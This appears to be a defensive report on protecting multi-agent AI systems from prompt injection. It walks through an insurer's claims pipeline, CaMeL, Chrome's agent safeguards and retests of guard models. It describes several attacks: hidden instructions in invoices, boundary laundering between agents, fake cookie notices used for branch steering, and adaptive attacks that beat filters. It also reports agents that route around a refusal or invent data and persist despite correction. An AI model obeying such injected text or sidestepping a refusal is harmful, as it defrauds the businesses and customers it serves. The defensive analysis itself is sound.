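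The insurer should therefore make sure that a refusal stops the claim. If the assessment agent rejects a suspicious invoice, the orchestrator may treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for another agent that will accept the invoice. An ordinary program can prevent this by freezing the claim after any refusal until a person has reviewed it.

The success rates are not a reliable guide to current products, because all four models date from 2024 and the researchers tested no defences. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from having several agents, because the researchers did not include a comparison with the same attack on one agent that had all the tools, which is the kind of test that Yang and colleagues recommend. Some of the gap between the new attack and the older injections may just reflect better wording.

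### Following one payment request

An insurer can't rely on each agent to judge whether the previous agent's request is legitimate, but it can have ordinary software check who sent the request and what that sender may ask for. For example, the triage agent might ask the assessment agent to pay a $450 claim for storm damage to a customer's roof.

For these checks to work, the insurer must give each running agent its own pair of cryptographic keys before the claim arrives. The agent's software signs messages with the private key, and any recipient can verify the signature with the public key. A certificate from the insurer links the public key to the agent and to a named person responsible for it. Reid and colleagues want separate identities even for identical copies of an agent. They advise against shared accounts and borrowed user credentials, which make it hard to tell which agent acted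 and for whom. The private key should stay in the software around the model and never enter the prompt, because an attacker may get the model to reveal anything it has read.

When the triage agent contacts the assessment agent, each sends the other a new random number to sign. The signatures prove that both agents hold the right keys, and the new numbers prevent an intruder from reusing an old signature. This is called mutual authentication. If only the triage agent had to prove its identity, it might send the customer's bank details to an impostor.

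The assessment agent's software then looks up the triage agent in a registry, which lists the agents the insurer permits, which other agents each may call and for what purpose. The agent that drafts the insurer's marketing emails also has a valid certificate, but its registry entry does not allow it to request payments. ServiceNow's teams serve a similar purpose, but by default they include every agent on the same assistant. The insurer would be safer starting with an empty list and adding each permitted connection.

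The payment system then checks authorisation by applying its fixed limits on amount and account and checking whether the claim is still open. It repeats these checks for every order, even if it approved a similar one a minute earlier, because a manager may have frozen the claim in the meantime. Under Reid and colleagues' principle, a request from another agent never counts as proof that anybody authorised it.

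The insurer's claims database can issue the authority to pay, since the triage agent doesn't have that authority and so can't delegate it. When the claim opens, the database creates a signed mandate that lets the assessment agent make one payment of up to $500, to the account on the policy, within the next hour. If the assessment agent starts a helper to read the invoice, it may pass on part of its authority, such as permission to open that file, but never more than it holds. Expiry limits the harm from a stolen mandate or from a helper that keeps running after its parent has stopped. Reid and colleagues also recommend shutting down such helpers automatically.

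A narrow mandate would also have stopped Costello's attack. The administrator only wanted an agent to categorise one ticket. If the agents had been authorised only to read and label that ticket, none of them could have opened another, whatever team they belonged to. ServiceNow's closest equivalent is role masking, which restricts the roles an agent can use while it acts for a user. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) also recommends inherited roles, identity types and narrower roles to limit agents to the permissions they need. But a role usually covers a whole kind of work, so it may still give an agent access to many tickets when the task concerns one.

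### A malicious request from a genuine agent

ServiceNow also had a different kind of failure, which proper authentication would have prevented. In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a flaw that it named BodySnatcher. Knowles (2026) reports in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* that an attacker with no credentials, knowing only an employee's email address, could impersonate that employee, including an administrator, and make agents act in their name. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public register of software flaws, lists affected versions of both the Now Assist agents and the programming interface of ServiceNow's chat assistant.

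It would not have addressed Costello's earlier finding, in which every agent and user was genuine. ServiceNow allows only agents with credentials to interact with sensitive environments, but both agents in his test were ServiceNow's own.

The roofer could exploit the insurer in the same way. Suppose the repair should cost $300, but a hidden line in his invoice leads the triage agent to request $450. Although the mandate limits how much the insurer can lose, the request passes every check and the insurer overpays by $150.

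After such a payment, signed messages still let an investigator find the agent that first produced the $450 figure, and then the document it had read. Reid and colleagues warn that this tracing can be difficult in longer chains, where the harm may result from many steps that were each reasonable.

### Fixed fields in place of free text

Reid and colleagues suggest replacing a free paragraph with named fields, which also restrict what a genuine agent can pass on. A program can reject this structured handoff if a field is missing or contains the wrong type of content. Their example for a claims-triage agent has five fields, each of which the insurer could check.

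| Field | What a program can check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | The claim exists and is open | The number of another customer's open claim |
| Policy number | The policy belongs to the claimant | A genuine policy with a false clause in the document store |
| Date of incident | The policy was in force that day | A false date within the period of cover |
| Amount | It is a number and matches the invoice | An inflated invoice |
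| Supporting documents | The files are in the insurer's store | Anything written in the files |

The form has no place for a sentence such as "approve this claim in full", so agents cannot pass the roofer's instruction to each other as prose. The instruction can still change a value before the triage agent fills in the form. Comparing fields can reveal some of these errors, for example when the claim number and the policy number belong to different people. A field for general comments would remove much of the protection, since it could contain the instruction.

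The supporting documents are the largest remaining vulnerability. If the assessment agent opens the invoice to check the amount, it reads the hidden line directly, so the form doesn't protect it.

Much of the case for structured handoffs concerns ordinary mistakes. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for the airport and class of travel would have prompted the booking agent to ask. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and others in which poor coordination of this sort caused about one in three failures of multi-agent systems. An insurer might therefore adopt the forms even if it were not worried about attackers.

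A form covers only its own handoff, but agents also influence one another through shared memory and files. By default, ServiceNow's software carries a summary of its short-term memory from one task to the next within a conversation. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

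Nobody attacked these agents, and giving each one a certificate would not have helped. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. The insurer could label the notes its agents leave on a claim in the same way, so that the assessment agent can tell whether a figure came from the original invoice or from another agent.

### Where the insurer's control ends

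So far the insurer has run every agent in the system and can therefore issue all the certificates, maintain the registry and change any form. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. It is the first of their three tiers, which they distinguish by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. They warn that organisations can mistakenly classify themselves in this tier. For example, once a customer uses an AI browser to file a claim, the insurer's agents are dealing with an agent that the insurer does not control.

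The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations operate under shared rules. For example, the insurer and a network of builders might exchange invoices through a common platform. Reid and colleagues put Allianz's claims agents in this tier when customers, or the agents they use, connect under agreed terms. The insurer still controls its own agents and payment limits, but it can't inspect the model or instructions behind a builder's agent. It depends on the platform to verify identities and enforce a common message format.

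Participants can misunderstand each other even when they use a common format. The insurer might use a field called "authorised" to mean that it accepts a quotation, while the roofer takes it as a promise to pay. The roofer could then start work, and the insurer could not reverse the commitment alone. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend shared definitions, periods in which either side can cancel, and an agreed way to settle disputes. Each participant should also sign the records of what its agents did. The roofer's signature on a record of finished repairs would commit him to that account, but it would not prove that he repaired the roof.

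In the third tier, open environments, no authority governs the whole system. Agents may follow voluntary standards, but an organisation has to treat each unfamiliar agent as untrusted and verify whatever it can. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. One participant had posted 60 duplicates. The figures count attempts, not successes, but they suggest that an agent reading such a platform will often meet hostile text. An insurer that accepts claims from unknown agents can still enforce its own mandates and payment limits, but it has no registry covering those agents and may have nobody to hold responsible for a false claim.

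An agent can also move its owner into this tier without anyone deciding to. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from a bot they controlled. To prevent this, the insurer can list the services its agents may contact and block all others. If the roofer's agent proposes moving the conversation to an unlisted messaging service, the insurer's software should then refuse the connection, even if the triage agent has agreed.

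## Separating the models that read untrusted text from those that decide, in CaMeL and Google Chrome

Fixed fields keep the roofer's hidden instruction out of the messages between the insurer's agents, but the assessment agent still reads it when it opens the invoice. To close that gap, the insurer would have to keep invoices away from any model with access to the payment tool. Simon Willison proposed the general idea in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted instructions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the quarantined model follows a hostile instruction, it can only give a wrong answer.

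A wrong answer can do damage even when the assistant takes exactly the steps its user wanted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which an assistant reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him the time of a meeting. Anyone who posts a false address in the channel could receive the message. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that adds a way to control the data as well as the steps.

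### How CaMeL works

The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. Before any component reads outside text, the model writes a program in a restricted form of Python that carries out the whole task. When the program needs a fact from an email or document, it calls the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a form the program specifies, such as a date or a number.

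An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It stores each answer from the quarantined model as a variable, and the privileged model never receives the contents. An instruction in an invoice therefore cannot reach the model that wrote the plan.

The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. When the program computes a value from other values, the new value inherits their sources, so a figure that the quarantined model took from an invoice still counts as coming from the invoice. Security researchers have used this technique, data-flow tracking, since the 1970s.

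Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the values and their labels against a rule written in advance, then allows or denies the call. For example, one rule that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

### One claim, step by step

The insurer could rebuild its claims system as a single CaMeL agent. Suppose a customer again emails the roofer's $300 invoice for storm damage, with the hidden line that raises the amount to $450. This time the line also asks for the money to go to the roofer's own account. The claims database has already opened a numbered claim, and the insurer's standing instruction is to assess each claim and pay what the policy covers. From that instruction and the claim number, the privileged model writes this program:

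1. Look up the claim number in the database and fetch the policy and the customer's bank account.
2. Fetch the email and the invoice.
3. Ask the quarantined model for the date of the damage and the amount on the invoice.
4. If the policy was not in force on that date, send the claim to a claims manager and stop.
5. Otherwise, pay the amount to the customer's account.

Suppose the quarantined model reads the hidden line at step 3 and follows it. The model has no payment tool and cannot add a sixth step to a finished program. It also cannot return the roofer's account number, because the program accepts only a date and an amount, but it can still report $450 as the amount.

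At step 5, the interpreter checks the payment against the insurer's rule. The account must come from the insurer's own records, and its label shows that it does. The amount comes from the invoice, and the rule permits this for amounts up to $500. The interpreter therefore pays $450, and the insurer still loses $150.

The labels matter more if the privileged model writes a careless program. If step 3 had also asked for the bank account on the invoice, and step 5 had used it, the interpreter would have traced the account to the invoice and blocked the payment. If the program tried to email the claim file to the roofer, the interpreter would block the email because the readers label allows only the insurer and the customer to read the customer's bank details.

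The insurer could try to save the $150 by comparing the amount with typical prices for the work and sending unusual claims to a manager. This would be better than a stricter rule that accepts amounts only from trusted sources. The price of a repair normally appears only on the repairer's invoice, so that rule would block nearly every honest claim.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions that appear in a plan made from trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan the program follows, as a false date of damage would at step 4, but it cannot add a branch. The guarantee holds even if the quarantined model obeys every hostile instruction it reads, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

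How well the data is protected depends on the labels and the rules. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to examine small examples, including an agent that handles both private notes and a hostile email. Without labels, the quarantined model can quote the notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. Labels let the interpreter stop that reply whatever the quarantined model does. But an attacker who can see the contents of refused requests may still learn something about the notes. The insurer should therefore tell outsiders nothing about why a payment or message failed.

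Labels can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "yes" whenever a customer's email mentions a flood. The value may look trusted because the privileged model wrote the word "yes", even though the email determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind and that their own extension inherits the flaw.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the initial request. If an insurer's claims clerk pastes a customer's email into the instruction box, CaMeL treats the email as the insurer's own instructions. No label can correct this afterwards, so the insurer needs a separate field for pasted material.

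Rules can also be incomplete. CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily require that every claim eventually ends in a payment, a refusal or a referral. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that explores every path through the program before it runs. If a path breaks a requirement, the software returns that path to the privileged model as an example of what to repair. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, this check caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen requirements that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result gives little indication of how often such plans occur.

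### Lost tasks and added cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Testers add hostile text to the material the agent reads, then count the attacks that succeed and the tasks the agent completes. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences and had a "comparatively modest" effect on the number of tasks completed. Ilia Shumailov, one of those colleagues, also helped design CaMeL.

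Other researchers found a larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the rival completed 59. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a newer comparison of seven defences, between 1.0% and 1.7% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and CaMeL completed about 13% of tasks without an attack.

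These completion rates depend on the model, the tasks and the rules. The rules in *Beyond Instruction Override* required controlling values, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields. This strict rule, which would stop the insurer from paying invoices, may explain part of the low rate. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL and their own checker both blocked 17 tasks although the test contained no attacks, so CaMeL's false alarm rate was at least 18%.

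Many failures are unrelated to security rules. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a precise description of the results to every tool. Most of the remaining failures still occurred because the plan was fixed before the agent saw the data. For example, a customer might write that a corrected invoice will follow tomorrow. An ordinary agent could decide to wait, but the program above would pay today. In other failures, an agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, which the program treated as correct. At the insurer, that could mean assessing a claim under last year's policy.

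CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only adjust prompts or filter text. For the insurer, the larger expense would probably be staff to handle the claims that the program cannot finish.

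CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

Giving each of the insurer's agents its own copy of CaMeL would not be enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent all used CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

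The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans. The orchestrator then put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated the sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

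They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose one agent directs another and either can read untrusted text. If the directing agent reads it, some requests will lead that agent to include the text in an instruction to its subordinate. If the subordinate reads the text, it can return it to the directing agent, which may then include it in the next instruction. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return, as most useful agents can.

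The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into an instruction and a set of sealed values, which keep their labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the values by name but cannot read them. If the insurer adopted this, the triage agent would tell the assessment agent to assess the attached claim and would send the $450 separately, with a label tracing it to the invoice. The fixed fields in the previous section restrict what one agent can write to another, but multi-CaMeL also hides the contents from the model that plans.

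A multi-agent version of AgentDojo tested five models with 949 attacks each. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL made the weaker models more secure, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without extra protection, so these attacks were too easy to show what multi-CaMeL adds to it. Multi-CaMeL also assumes a strict hierarchy of agents and does not yet cover agents that communicate as equals or share a memory.

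### Attacks that follow the plan

Plans with many branches give an attacker more opportunities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the privileged model cannot see the screen, it has to plan for every situation that might arise. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

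An attacker can exploit a branch that the plan already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, most plans include a step that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so an agent that tried to close it went to the attacker's website. The attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the user's plan included a click on a cookie notice.

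*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one that only separated the two models. Before the agent reads anything, the paper's system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch, such as which websites it may contact and which values it may send. Software at the network connection then enforces those limits. No attack succeeded against COBRA in 199 test cases, and it kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks.

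The researchers designed each group of attacks to test a particular part of COBRA, and their attacker could not see or adapt to the plan. The result is good evidence that the parts work as intended, but weaker evidence about attacks the designers did not anticipate. The lesson for the insurer is to limit each branch's permissions separately. For instance, the branch that refers a claim to a manager does not need permission to pay.

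### How Chrome divides the work

Google Chrome has an agent that can shop, fill in forms and move between websites for its user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, cites CaMeL as a partial inspiration, but Chrome's planning model, unlike CaMeL's, reads web pages. Google instead isolates a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes.

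| Part | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request and the content of permitted pages | Propose the next action |
| User Alignment Critic | A description of the proposed action, without raw web content | Approve or reject the action |
| Injection classifier | Every page that the agent sees | Stop actions based on a page it judges hostile |
| Site gate | The sites that the planner proposes, without untrusted web content | Decide which sites are relevant to the task |

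Parker accepts that the planner is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. The critic therefore checks only whether an action serves the user's goal. If the user asks for a T-shirt and the planner tries to open their email, the critic should reject the action and send its reasons back to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

A critic of this kind would probably approve the roofer's $450, because a payment to the customer's account on an open claim looks routine. The critic is also a model and can misjudge an action even without an attacker. Its isolation does keep text on a web page from reaching it directly.

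The site gate limits the damage if both models fail. Under Google's design, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome hides content from other sites, including unrelated advertisements within a permitted page. Information from the read-only sites can go only to sites on the second list. An agent could also leak private data inside a web address, so a fixed check allows addresses written by the model only if they are known and public. The first release tracked only the second list.

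Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never has direct access to the passwords. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to complete the step. Google was still improving the accuracy of these checks, so Chrome may not always ask.

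Google tests the whole design with software that generates malicious websites in an isolated environment. Security researchers write the initial attacks and language models produce variations. The tests focus on attacks that could steal money or passwords, and on social media posts and advertisements, where one attacker can reach many people. Engineers compare the attack success rate before and after each change. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious flaws. Parker publishes neither an attack success rate nor a false alarm rate, so it is hard to say how well the layers work.

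In August 2026, Google described much the same arrangement in *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). The post lists the critic, the limits on sites and the requests for approval, and adds that Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent visited. Companies can also apply their data-protection rules to agents, and an agent cannot open or export data that its employee is not allowed to open or export. Berschadski goes further than Parker by promising that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action. His post is aimed at business customers and contains no test results to support the change in wording.

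### A proof for actions and a measurement for text

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a design that lets a model read untrusted text but gives it no authority to act. Each input is ranked by how it arrived. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. Any value that combines several inputs takes the lowest of their ranks. A fixed program, the monitor, takes the task from the highest-ranking input and permits an action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough.

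Shkolnikov proves that lower-ranking text cannot change the task or authorise an action. Software checked 8,729 combinations of inputs without finding an exception, and a short mathematical argument extends the result to any number of inputs. The proof assumes that the monitor is sound, along with the code that assigns the ranks and the code that carries out actions, but it assumes nothing about the model.

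The text the model writes has no such guarantee. To protect it, the same model first rewrites each lower-ranking input as plain facts, without commands, and then answers from labelled blocks of text. Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model from Google. The share of attacks it resisted rose from 27% to 94%. Quality on harmless tasks fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of only one task out of 30.

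Shkolnikov then had a different model revise its attacks in response to the defence. The system resisted 87% of them, whether the attacker had a copy of the defence or saw only the answers. Each of those two tests had 30 scenarios, so the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 95%. None of the 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded, as expected from the proof. Shkolnikov ran the tests himself and invites others to attack the system.

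In a typical failure, which was harmless, the model was asked to summarise the relationship between two characters but followed a hidden instruction and wrote a haiku. A false fact would be more serious at an insurer, and there is little evidence that the defence helps against those. The system resisted 82% of planted false facts with the defence and 67% without it, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

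### Can a classifier be a security boundary?

Researchers who favour separation argue that nobody should rely on a classifier to keep an attacker from a dangerous tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues object that defences based on learned behaviour give no hard guarantee. Shkolnikov cites an old computer security requirement that any mechanism enforcing access must be tamper-proof, always in use and small enough to verify completely. A language model is far too large for that. Attackers can also adapt to a classifier, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences with low attack success rates in fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time when attackers adapted.

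Defenders of guard models reply that many useful tasks cannot be planned before the agent reads the text. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests this with 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. All require the agent to change its plan as it works and follow some helpful instructions from third parties. For example, an agent that has to follow a website's registration instructions cannot treat everything on the page as data. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks under these conditions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* adds that a model which cleans the text before the agent reads it can provide similar or better security than earlier defences at a lower cost.

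That last claim is based on AgentDojo's attacks, so it does not establish that the cleaning model would stop an attacker who adapted to it. In *AgentDyn*, the classifier PromptGuard2 also did poorly at stopping attacks, as did two defences that rely on careful prompt wording. The paper therefore does not show that guard models solve the problem of open-ended tasks.

The choice depends mainly on whether outside text should help decide what the agent does next. In most insurance claims it should not. The insurer's programmers could write the five-step program themselves and review it once, which would remove the privileged model and many of the planning failures that lowered CaMeL's scores. A browser agent handles a much wider range of tasks, so Google has good reason to combine a classifier with limits on which sites the agent can access and requests for confirmation.

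Models still make some judgements under this separation. In CaMeL a model writes the plan, and in COBRA a model also sets the limits on each branch. Either model could make a mistake, but the attacker cannot choose what the mistake is, because the model has not yet read anything the attacker wrote.

Guard models are still useful within these limits. A label can show that the $450 came from the roofer's invoice, but noticing that the repair should have cost $300 takes judgement about roofs and prices. The insurer could have a model compare invoices with past claims, as long as the model can only hold payments for review and cannot approve any that the fixed rules would refuse.

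## Retesting published guardrails, and how to test one properly

An insurer will probably choose a guard model by its published scores. Those scores usually come from public collections of attacks, which the model's developers may also have used in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested whether guard models score as well on unpublished attacks.

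Young tested ten publicly available guard models, from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 of the prompts came from public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, and Young wrote the other 145 for the test. Young ran each prompt through each model once, and the model either blocked it or let it through. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, classifying 85.3% of all the prompts correctly. But it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

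### Why the best guard model did badly on new prompts

Some of the fall in accuracy could come from the mix of prompts. In Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that rarely blocks anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so it scores higher on the public set even if the attacks in both sets are equally hard. The same totals can be used to work out how many of the harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges in the last column cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

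| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but it caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of prompts explains the fall. The mix explains very little of the fall in Qwen3Guard's accuracy.

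Young suspects contamination, meaning that the public test prompts were in the model's training data, but accepts that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts may have been harder. Most public prompts state a harmful aim openly, for example by asking for a script that hijacks somebody's computer. Many of the new ones come with a respectable excuse. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to the company's vendor database, which an honest supplier might also ask. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may be biased towards styles of attack that seemed likely to work. A fairer comparison would use new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones, but Young's set had only about 20.

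Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) avoided the uncertainty about training data by training the classifiers himself. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts, and measured how often a classifier scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text. When he tested a classifier built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with new examples from the datasets it had trained on, the figure was 99.6%. When he left a whole dataset out of training and tested the classifier on that dataset, the figure fell to 91.2%. For classifiers built on three other language models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

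A guard model can therefore score too well on prompts it has never seen if it was trained on other text from the same source. Fomin found that a classifier could tell which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time. If all the emails in the training data are harmless, a guard model may learn that anything formatted like an email is safe, which would be a serious problem at the insurer. The gap Fomin found is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's, but he used different models and a different measure. Familiar sources and harder prompts probably both contributed to Young's result.

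A sharp drop in score can also mean that the test was wrong for the product. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that Protect AI's prompt-injection detector scored a perfect 1 on one public dataset and 0 on another, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. The second dataset mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. Fomin found that the detector also caught none of the harmful requests in his own data, but it was probably never meant to catch them because it was built to detect prompt injection.

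Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. This is a poor measure by itself, because a model that guessed at random would lose none. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least, but it missed about half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. The insurer needs the attack success rate and the false alarm rate on its own kind of traffic.

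### Attackers who adjust to the defence

An attacker can see a refusal and try something else, but a fixed set of prompts, even a new one, doesn't change in response to the guard model. Adaptive testing imitates this behaviour by using an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences adaptively. Their automated attacks proposed a text, then used the defence's response to propose a better one. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and checked every successful attack by hand. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

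Four of the twelve defences were filters that screen text, like the insurer's guard model. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks resembled routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many legitimate messages. Other kinds of defence did no better. Two that rely on careful prompt wording had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

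These results are for an unusually well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computing power and, for the filters, showed the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. The dishonest roofer sees no scores and might send only one invoice. The rates also describe attacks refined over many rounds, so they do not mean that 90 of a stranger's first 100 emails would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

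On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This is a good reason to include people in a test, but weaker evidence that one person is better than the software, because hundreds of people worked on the same problems.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found something similar in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, the benchmark later used to test CaMeL. With the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks on some of its office tasks and then measured them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

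The model and the type of task were the same, so the rise came from the attacks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and workplace-chat settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a particular system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the 81% figure doesn't show how current models would do. But a current model's low attack success rate may be misleading if it was measured with attacks written for the model's predecessors.

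### Retests of current guard models

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guard models in a single run. On three groups of test data, Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed between 16% and 69% of the hostile texts, with false alarm rates from 5% to 24%. Qwen3Guard-8B missed between 8% and 26%, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The paper flags some of an NVIDIA model's scores because test data may have leaked into that model's training. The paper's main purpose is to present a rival guard model, so its tests may have been chosen to suit that model. Qwen3Guard did well here but collapsed on Young's new prompts, which shows how much a ranking depends on the test set.

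A good average can also conceal types of jailbreak that a guardrail misses entirely. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on ten types of jailbreak. PromptGuard stopped every example of some types and none of two others. Llama Guard 4 stopped all of one of those two types, but only about half of a type that PromptGuard always stopped. Of all the jailbreaks aimed at one of the language models in the test, Llama Guard 4 detected 72% and OpenAI's moderation service 40%. Those averages could have been quite different with a different mix of types. Chang and colleagues also propose a rival system, and the models they protected were old and had weak defences of their own.

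*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors on indirect injection, the insurer's main worry, by appending instructions to harmless emails and tables. Some of the instructions were inoffensive and only changed what the model would do, for example by making it answer in another language. Two detectors missed 69% of these and the third missed 97%. The roofer's request to approve the full amount is just as inoffensive, so a detector that looks for harmful wording may miss it.

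Many of the missed attacks would have failed anyway. When Biswas gave all the hidden instructions to two small language models with no other protection, about two in five worked. The detectors were no better at catching the ones that worked. He also stresses that the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. This mostly follows from his thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any attack that scored higher would have been caught, so the missed ones had to have scores close to zero.

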